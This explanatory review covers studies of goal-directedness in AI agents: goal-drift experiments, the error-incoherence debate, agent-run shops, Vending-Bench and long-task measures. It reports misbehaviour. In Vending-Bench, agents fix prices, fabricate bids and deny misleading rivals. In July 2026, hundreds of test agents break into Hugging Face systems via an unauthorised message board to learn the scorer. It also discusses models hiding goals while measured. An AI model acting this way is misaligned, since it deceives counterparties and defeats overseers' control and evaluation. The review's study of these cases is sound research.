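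A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model pursues goals weakly in general. Developers also train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which Everitt and colleagues point out could conflict with measuring a block ten times. The results are from early 2025 and exclude reasoning models because those models kept inventing the environment's replies.

### Looking inside an agent in a maze

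Behaviour alone can't always distinguish an agent that isn't pursuing its goal from one that is pursuing it with a mistaken picture of the world. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore examined a model's internals as well as its actions. They told GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller relative of the model in Bose's framing experiment, to reach a goal square on a grid, one move at a time. The prompt showed the whole grid as text.

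Every move the model made was a best move on grids without inner walls, compared with 67 percent of moves in the densest mazes. Arghal and colleagues also reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal, none of which changes the difficulty. The model did about equally well each time. This resembles description invariance but is weaker, because a model could do equally well on a maze and its mirror image while taking quite different routes.

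The model also handled intermediate goals. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal square in every run. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still nearly always reached the goal but picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wasted moves were towards the key. They suspect the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games.

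The model seems more likely to have taken the key out of habit than to have had an aim of its own, though an aim is possible because nobody asked for the key. An experimenter could check by moving the key farther from the route and counting the extra steps the model takes to get it.

Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. Before the model began to reason, a probe could identify what was in about three-quarters of the squares. It placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, even on the largest grids, but it was poor at locating walls. After the model had reasoned, the map was harder to read, but the model's next move was easier to predict. A probe predicted it correctly 66 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

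The decoded maps help explain some of the model's failures. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one, which suggests that the model was often heading for the goal with an inaccurate map. Some of these matches are probably luck, because several moves can be equally good on a grid with few walls. In the densest mazes, the figure was only 37 percent.

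There is also little evidence yet that the model uses the information the probes found. Arghal and colleagues edited its internal activity to represent the agent or the goal as being somewhere else. This changed the model's choices only when they edited every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text.

Ngo complained that nobody knows what preferences would look like inside a network, and a decoded map with the goal marked on it is at least a start on an answer. But the goal was in the prompt, and a model asked only to describe the grid would need much the same map. The researchers also trained the probes on grids where they already knew the goal's location, and they would have no such labels for a goal of the model's own.

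### Keeping to a goal under pressure

An agent on a long task must also keep the same goal. Researchers call a gradual departure from an assigned goal "goal drift". In the first controlled test, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025, *Technical Report*) put models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they held. Each quarter, the model received news articles and emails containing arguments for the other goal but no orders to switch.

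Arike and colleagues compared each run under pressure with a run without it. If a model put 80 percent of its available money into the right stocks without pressure and 60 percent with it, its drift score was 0.2. They tested four models from 2024, and all drifted to some extent. With a prompt that only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A prompt that stressed the "one and only goal" reduced drift in every case, and with that prompt Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal almost perfectly, even in the hardest setting.

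The difference in drift (0.51–0.93 versus 0.25–0.37) could arise because the model cares about the climate, or because the emails about polluted groundwater were more persuasive than those about pension shortfalls.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. With a strongly worded prompt, these models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters. But when they took over a fund that an older model, GPT-4o mini, had already steered away from its goal, Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash read the record of past decisions and continued in the same direction. Reasoning versions resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 did so consistently across the fund experiments.

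In another version, the instructions were to minimise emissions until the fund passed a certain threshold, then switch to profit. GPT-4o mini again ran the fund first, and the newer models replaced it ten quarters after the switch should have happened. Most of them recognised that the goal was now profit and put each quarter's new money into profitable stocks. But they kept the low-emission stocks they had inherited, even though their instructions were to use the whole budget, including current holdings.

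This looks a lot like mental accounting. A dollar in an old stock is worth the same as a new dollar, so a fund manager seeking profit should move both. Menon and colleagues don't call it that, and the models may just have been copying a record in which nobody sold those stocks. Still, a model could answer the lost-ticket question without bias and then manage a fund this way.

An agent that resists change may be failing to follow its instructions. In another test, Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the record, after 15 quarters, replacing the goal of profit with low emissions. GPT and Gemini models adopted the new goal at once. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, the goal they had been given 15 quarters earlier, probably because they were following their own past behaviour. To an observer who saw only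 their trades, this could look like a firm commitment to profit.

When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, the GPT models followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user. How well a model appears to follow its goal therefore depends partly on which of the two assigned goals the experimenter measures it against.

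In a hospital version, Menon and colleagues told models to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency queue. Critical patients had a 20 percent chance of dying at every step, and messages urged the model to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models kept to the insurance rule. Those that departed from it received a higher drift score, but a model with stable moral aims of its own might well depart from it too, so a higher score doesn't show whether a model drifted or acted on such aims. With only five runs per condition, the experiment was also too small to settle much.

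An agent can also keep pursuing a goal but stop observing the limits on it. For instance, a user might forbid an agent to delete anything in a certain folder, give it other work for a while, and then tell it to resume the first job. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) studies failures in which the agent resumes a task but no longer follows a safety rule from earlier in the conversation. The paper reports this failure across seven models, using 412 test cases that involve six kinds of tools. The rate reached 11.5 percent on GPT-5.5, a newer model than any in the fund experiments.

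GPT-5.5 had no failures of this kind in tests where added software restored the earlier rules and checked each action before the agent carried it out. This supports the view that coherence can belong to the whole process rather than to the network, because the same model became more coherent when the software kept track of the rules.

### Consistent mistakes and random ones

An agent that fails may have pursued the wrong outcome every time, or it may have gone wrong differently on each attempt. The distinction matters for the coherence argument, which predicts that capable systems will become consistent, whatever they are aiming at. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is of each kind. They gave a model the same problem at least 30 times and split its average error into bias, which is the consistent part, and variance, which is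 the variation between attempts:

error = bias² + variance.

Error-incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and four invented models each answer it four times.

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 11, 13, 11, 13 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
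| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 9, 11, 9, 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two models have the same error-incoherence, although one is much more accurate, because the measure describes what a model's errors are made of and doesn't depend on their size. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a probability-based version with the same interpretation.

The experimenters tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, answering questions about AI safety, and fixing faults in real software. As with the block towers, they set the models' goal, which was either a correct answer or a program that passed its tests.

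The models' errors were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard problems take longer, so difficulty could explain much of this. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared long and short attempts at the same problem. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, although they succeeded about as often. Yet giving models a larger allowance for reasoning slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4, perhaps because they had more opportunity to notice and correct mistakes.

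Averaging several attempts helped more reliably. It divides the variance by the number of attempts and leaves the bias unchanged. If bias² and variance are both 4, error-incoherence is 0.5. Averaging four attempts cuts the variance to 1 and error-incoherence to 0.2. This works for exam questions, but not for actions an agent can't undo, such as sending an email.

Hägele and colleagues sorted general-knowledge questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model in the test reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on the easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

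A similar effect appeared in small networks trained to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. They seemed to learn to head for the lowest point sooner than they learned to follow a long path there steadily.

Short economic-choice questions may well need little reasoning. Choosing between an 80 percent chance of 5,000 and a sure 3,500, for example, takes a line or two of arithmetic. Larger models were both more accurate and more consistent on questions that need little reasoning, so a capable model would probably answer economic-choice questions consistently even if it behaved erratically in a job lasting weeks. This is an inference, because Hägele and colleagues didn't test such questions, and their measure requires a correct answer, which the disease problem doesn't have.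 A simple way to check part of it would be to record how long models reason about framing questions.

### Scattered errors and a steady aim

Hägele and colleagues concluded that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics replied that the measure can't support that conclusion.

An archer whose arrows land all around the bullseye has an error-incoherence of 1, because her shots vary but their average is on target. She is clearly aiming at something. So inconsistent errors are compatible with a perfectly stable goal, and in this case the average position of the shots is good evidence of what the goal is.

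In *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* (2026), the LessWrong writer RobertM pointed out that the measure rates a broken model as extremely coherent if it gives the same answer to every question. He added that a very powerful model could make only tiny errors, almost all of them from variance, and could still have harmful goals. Another commenter noted that the best strategy is sometimes random. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably, and a measure that compares outcomes across games could count this as incoherence.

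One of the paper's authors replied that the measure covers only a model's failures. The author argued that a model secretly pursuing its own goal would repeatedly reach the same unwanted outcome, which would appear as bias. In a separate exchange with another commenter, RobertM argued that a deceptive model could look both friendly and "incoherent" for as long as anyone was measuring it. The measure could therefore detect a goal that affects behaviour during the test, but miss one that the model hides.

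Critics also questioned the results themselves. RobertM thought the summary gave too much weight to cases where larger models were less coherent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five question groups and rose slightly only in the hardest. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for why long attempts varied more than short ones. A short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long one can make a plausible case for more. The extra variation would then come from the question, whichever model was answering it.

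The authors accepted some of this criticism. One wrote that "coherence" had been a confusing name for their measure of how consistent errors are across repeated attempts, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what it implied for alignment. *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence" in its conference abstract and "error-incoherence" in the revised paper.

On long tasks, repeated attempts by the same model tend to fail in different ways, so steady, unbiased answers to short questions don't necessarily mean that a model will act coherently over a long task. The finding is much weaker evidence about whether models have goals, because an archer aiming at a target can also miss in a different direction with each shot.

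### Who decides what the goal is

All these experiments compare an agent's behaviour with a goal the experimenter wrote down. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because the result depends on how the observer describes the goal and the situation.

The main example is a mouse that heads towards a piece of cheese. It may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. Each description fits what the mouse has done so far, and an observer can always add another condition. In some settings, behaviour doesn't help identify the goal at all. For example, if there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse searching for cheese may look the same as one wandering about.

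The same difficulty affects the experiments with models. Measuring each block only once was a failure if Gemini 1.5 Pro's goal was to build the best towers it could, but it may have been about right if the goal was to build reasonable towers without taking too long. The models that kept their inherited stocks failed to maximise profit but did quite well at making profit with new money.

Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the method of Everitt and colleagues could in theory handle some awkward cases, because it accounts for what an agent can do. A stone, for example, cannot move, so its failure to move towards cheese is not evidence about its goals. But someone still has to state the goal for the method to work.

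This objection is less damaging than it sounds when the goal is assigned. The prompt states the goal, and people who use an agent want to know how well it pursues that goal, even if another description would fit its behaviour better. Different descriptions also make different predictions, which experimenters can test. If the mouse wants that particular piece of cheese, it should ignore a replacement. Arghal and colleagues ran a similar test when they removed the door and left the key.

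The objection is much stronger for a model's own aims, because nobody has written them down. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), models chose which goals to work on instead of being assigned them. Most models were more inclined than people to choose easy goals and to choose the same goal again. Most also preferred the first goal listed, while people did not.

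An observer could describe such a model as seeking easy success or as habitually picking the top item. Shuffling the list and changing the difficulty of each goal would help decide between these descriptions. If the model chose the easy goal wherever it appeared, the first description would predict its choices better. If it kept picking the top item however hard the task became, there would be little reason to credit it with a goal.

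## Observations of agents on long-running work

Since 2025, companies have put models in charge of shops and let them trade for weeks or months. These cases show how an agent spends real money when customers argue with it, which a simulated fund can't show. But they rarely have a control group, such as the same shop run by a human manager or by the same model under different instructions, so it is often unclear whether a loss came from the model, its tools, its customers or its location.

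### A shop in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes about a month in 2025 when Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set prices, searched for suppliers, kept notes, and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

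The shop lost money. Employees took a liking to tungsten cubes, and Claudius sold some at a loss because it quoted prices without doing any research. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to the shop had it for free.

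Not all of these mistakes involve inconsistency. Someone with consistent preferences could sell a cube at a loss because they hadn't looked up its cost. The discounts are a better example of inconsistency. Claudius gave Anthropic employees 25 percent off, although one of them told it that they made up 99 percent of its customers. If all customers spend similar amounts, this discount is almost the same as cutting every price by a quarter, so a shopkeeper who would refuse to do that should refuse the discount too. Claudius called the employee's point excellent and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

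Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to grant requests. A goal of pleasing customers could explain why Claudius sacrificed profit, but not why it didn't accept the soft drink offer. Buying the drink would have pleased the customer and earned up to $85, so an agent pursuing either goal should have accepted. Claudius may instead have had a collection of habits that different requests triggered.

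The agent also spent part of two days claiming to be a human who would deliver products while wearing a blue blazer. It then went back to running the shop as before. Anthropic doesn't know why this started or how the agent recovered, and there is little to compare a single episode with.

### Fewer discounts, more refunds

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers a second phase, in which Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 ran the business and weeks with a loss became rare. But Anthropic and Andon Labs had changed much more than the model. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock and had better research tools. Its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The employees had also begun to tire of pressing it for deals.

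So many things changed at once that nobody can tell how much the newer models contributed. Anthropic considers the required checks among the most effective changes, which fits the view that coherence can be a property of the whole process.

A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. After it arrived, the shop gave about 80 percent fewer discounts and half as many free items. But Seymour Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. This resembles mental accounting, because a $10 refund costs the shop as much as a $10 discount.

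There are also innocent explanations. A shop may owe a refund for a faulty product but rarely owes a discount, and a busier shop will have more refunds to pay. Anthropic reports how much the number of refunds changed, but not their value or the reasons for them. A fairer test would give the agent the same complaint many times and vary only whether it could settle it with a refund, a credit or a discount of equal value.

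The two agents also sometimes chatted all night instead of keeping to business, and their messages drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence" until Anthropic wrote firmer prompts.

Agent-run shops outside Anthropic have done badly. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a trial in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. The agent started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The reporters were trying to get free goods from it, so the trial tested its resistance to manipulation as much as its business sense.

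Andon Labs has since opened a shop for the public. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), a Claude-based agent called Luna manages the shop and its two employees, with $100,000 to spend and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The shop lost about $13,000 early on, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian article based on Bloomberg's reporting. Luna had ordered too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few staff for a busy weekend. It calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even, half of which goes to rent.

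Five months later the shop was still losing money and a visitor found no customers, according to an SFGate report summarised in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Human managers also lose money on new shops with high rents, so measuring how much of the loss is due to Luna would require a comparison with a similar shop run by a person.

### A simulated year of business

Simulations make models much easier to compare. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, each model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as possible from a vending machine. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The run ends early if the model fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000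 to 6,000 messages.

The table gives selected results from the leaderboard in late September 2026. Each is an average of five runs.

| Model | Final balance | Margin given by Andon Labs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | ± $1,367 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | ± $1,346 |

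Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. GPT-6 Astra made about a quarter of that. The best models used their tools at a steady rate all year and were good at finding low prices. This behavior is coherent, but the goal was assigned in the prompt, which states that only the bank balance at the end of the year will count.

An agent can also reach a high balance by being less scrupulous. According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 organised price-fixing in a version of the test where several agents compete, and it also sent rivals to expensive suppliers, which it denied several simulated months later. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 invented a competing offer to get a lower price and planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies. Claude Opus 5 also fabricated bids, broke agreements with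 other agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

Most of these tactics would tend to raise the balance, which the prompt had made the only measure of success, so using them doesn't show that these models want money or power. The models may also have suspected that the suppliers and customers were fictional, in which case lying to them would seem harmless.

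Models differ in what they will do for the same goal. Andon Labs found no deceptive tactics of this sort in Claude Opus 4.8, though the model still took part in some price-fixing. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that the model performed worse in business than its predecessors. A lower balance doesn't necessarily mean weaker pursuit of a goal, because the model may have been pursuing profit within limits that other models ignored.

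Changing the assigned goal would help show whether any of these agents has an aim of its own. For example, the prompt could ask the agent to keep prices as low as possible while covering its costs. If the agent still built up cash, that would be much stronger evidence of an independent interest in money than a record profit.

### The same model on gambles and in business

No study appears to have given a model framing and mental-accounting questions and then put it in charge of a business, but separate studies have included the same model. GPT-5.1 was among the reasoning models that came close to the expected-payoff benchmark in experiments by Ge and colleagues, but in Vending-Bench 2 it trusted its suppliers too much. According to Andon Labs, quoted in Futurism, it paid one supplier before receiving an order specification, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. It also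 bought cans of soda at $2.40 each and energy drinks at $6.

These results are compatible because a model can compare payoffs well and still lose money by believing a bad quote. The gambles came with stated odds or a list of past payoffs, while a model running a business has to judge for itself whether a supplier is honest. The studies also used different settings and tools, so we can't tell from them how often models that answer well also trade poorly.

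The overlap is less helpful for the models in Project Vend. Ciganovic and colleagues included Claude Sonnet 4.5 in their money-illusion survey but pooled its answers with those of five other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ran the first shop, was one of the two models that came closest to using their skills fully in the block-building tests. Its failure as a shopkeeper suggests that even a test of action may not predict performance on a longer job with more distractions.

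A direct test would be fairly simple in a simulation. Experimenters could save a run halfway through the simulated year and make copies. In some copies, they would ask the agent to choose between equivalent offers that are worded differently. In the others, the same offers would arrive as ordinary emails from suppliers. If the agent answered the questions consistently but the wording of the emails affected its purchases, the experiment would show that a single model can give consistent answers without acting coherently.

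### Long tasks and setbacks

The best-known measure of how long a task AI models can complete is the time horizon developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take to complete tasks and tests models on the same tasks. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure is best read as a rough lower bound.

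A 16-hour horizon means that the model completes about half of the tasks that would take a person 16 hours, so it isn't reliable at that length. The model itself may finish such a task much faster than a person. If its horizon were exactly 16 hours and the risk of failure were the same for every hour of the task, it would complete a 48-hour task only one time in eight.

A model must keep many steps directed at the same result to reach a long time horizon. But METR sets the task and decides what counts as success, so the time horizon measures how well a model pursues goals it is given.

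Persistence also includes recovering from setbacks. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, tested GPT-6 Astra in the game Minecraft for 141 hours, and the model got further than any other AI system had. Then an exploding monster destroyed the chest that held its best equipment and the bed that marked where it would restart after dying. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that the model did almost nothing but farm potatoes for the next several hours.

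Vals AI wrote that the model appeared defeated, but it may instead have been rebuilding its food supply, or it may have fallen into a safe routine and lost track of its larger plan. Rerunning the game from just before the explosion, sometimes with it and sometimes without, would at least show whether the loss caused the change in behavior. The same model led Vending-Bench 2, where the best models stayed active all year, so steady work in one environment doesn't guarantee it in another.

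### Agents that investigated their own test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents persisted at something nobody had asked them to do. During a test of cyber skills, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

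This was plainly purposeful conduct, since agents worked together over many steps and focused on a particular kind of information, but it is less clear whose purpose it was.

Training may have produced the aim. Developers train models on large numbers of automatically scored tasks, and a model that learns to work out what earns a high score may do better on many of them. It could then keep trying to score well in situations where nobody wants it to. If so, the agents would have acquired something like an aim of their own, and the test gave them an opportunity to pursue it.

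Alternatively, the agents may have carried an assigned task too far. They were taking a test, and knowing how the scorer worked could help them do well on it. Similarly, an overzealous employee might break into a client's office to find out what the client wanted. The break-in would serve the employee's assigned goal even though nobody had asked for it.

METR's finding about motive doesn't show which of these explanations is right. The agents' interest in the scorer could point to a broader concern with scoring, since stealing the answers might seem a more direct way to pass. But an agent trying to complete its task might also want to know which attempts would count as success. Agents' own messages are useful evidence of their plans, though the reasons models give sometimes omit what influenced them.

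The 700 agents exchanged messages, so a few may have persuaded the rest, and the group can't be counted as 700 independent observations. Nearly 500 others didn't join, which is evidence against any simple claim that training made this conduct inevitable, although some of them may never have had the chance. People investigated this test because it went wrong, so to estimate how common such behaviour is, they would also need to examine similar tests in which nothing happened.

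For now, the better explanation seems to be that the agents overextended their task, because this requires no aim beyond doing well on the test. To check this, experimenters could give agents an unscored job in a secure simulation and see whether they still looked for a scorer. They could also explain the scoring in full and make the highest score conflict with the user's request. An agent that kept putting its score ahead of the request, across unrelated tasks, would be good evidence of an aim produced by training. The two explanations can overlap, since training on scores may teach agents to overextend their tasks.

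### Purpose without a bias test

The agents in the Hugging Face incident took a series of actions that make sense as means to one result. So did Claude Opus 4.6 when it sent its rivals to expensive suppliers. Observers could see from these actions that the agents were working towards something, without knowing how they would answer the disease problem.

An agent can also act purposefully without being economically consistent. Claudius found suppliers of Dutch chocolate milk when a customer asked for it and reordered products when stock ran low, but it kept going back to discounts it had agreed made no sense. The strongest models in Vending-Bench 2 were persistent and also much better at buying. Anyone deciding whether to let an agent manage money would want to know whether it is both purposeful and economically consistent, and would have to measure the two separately.
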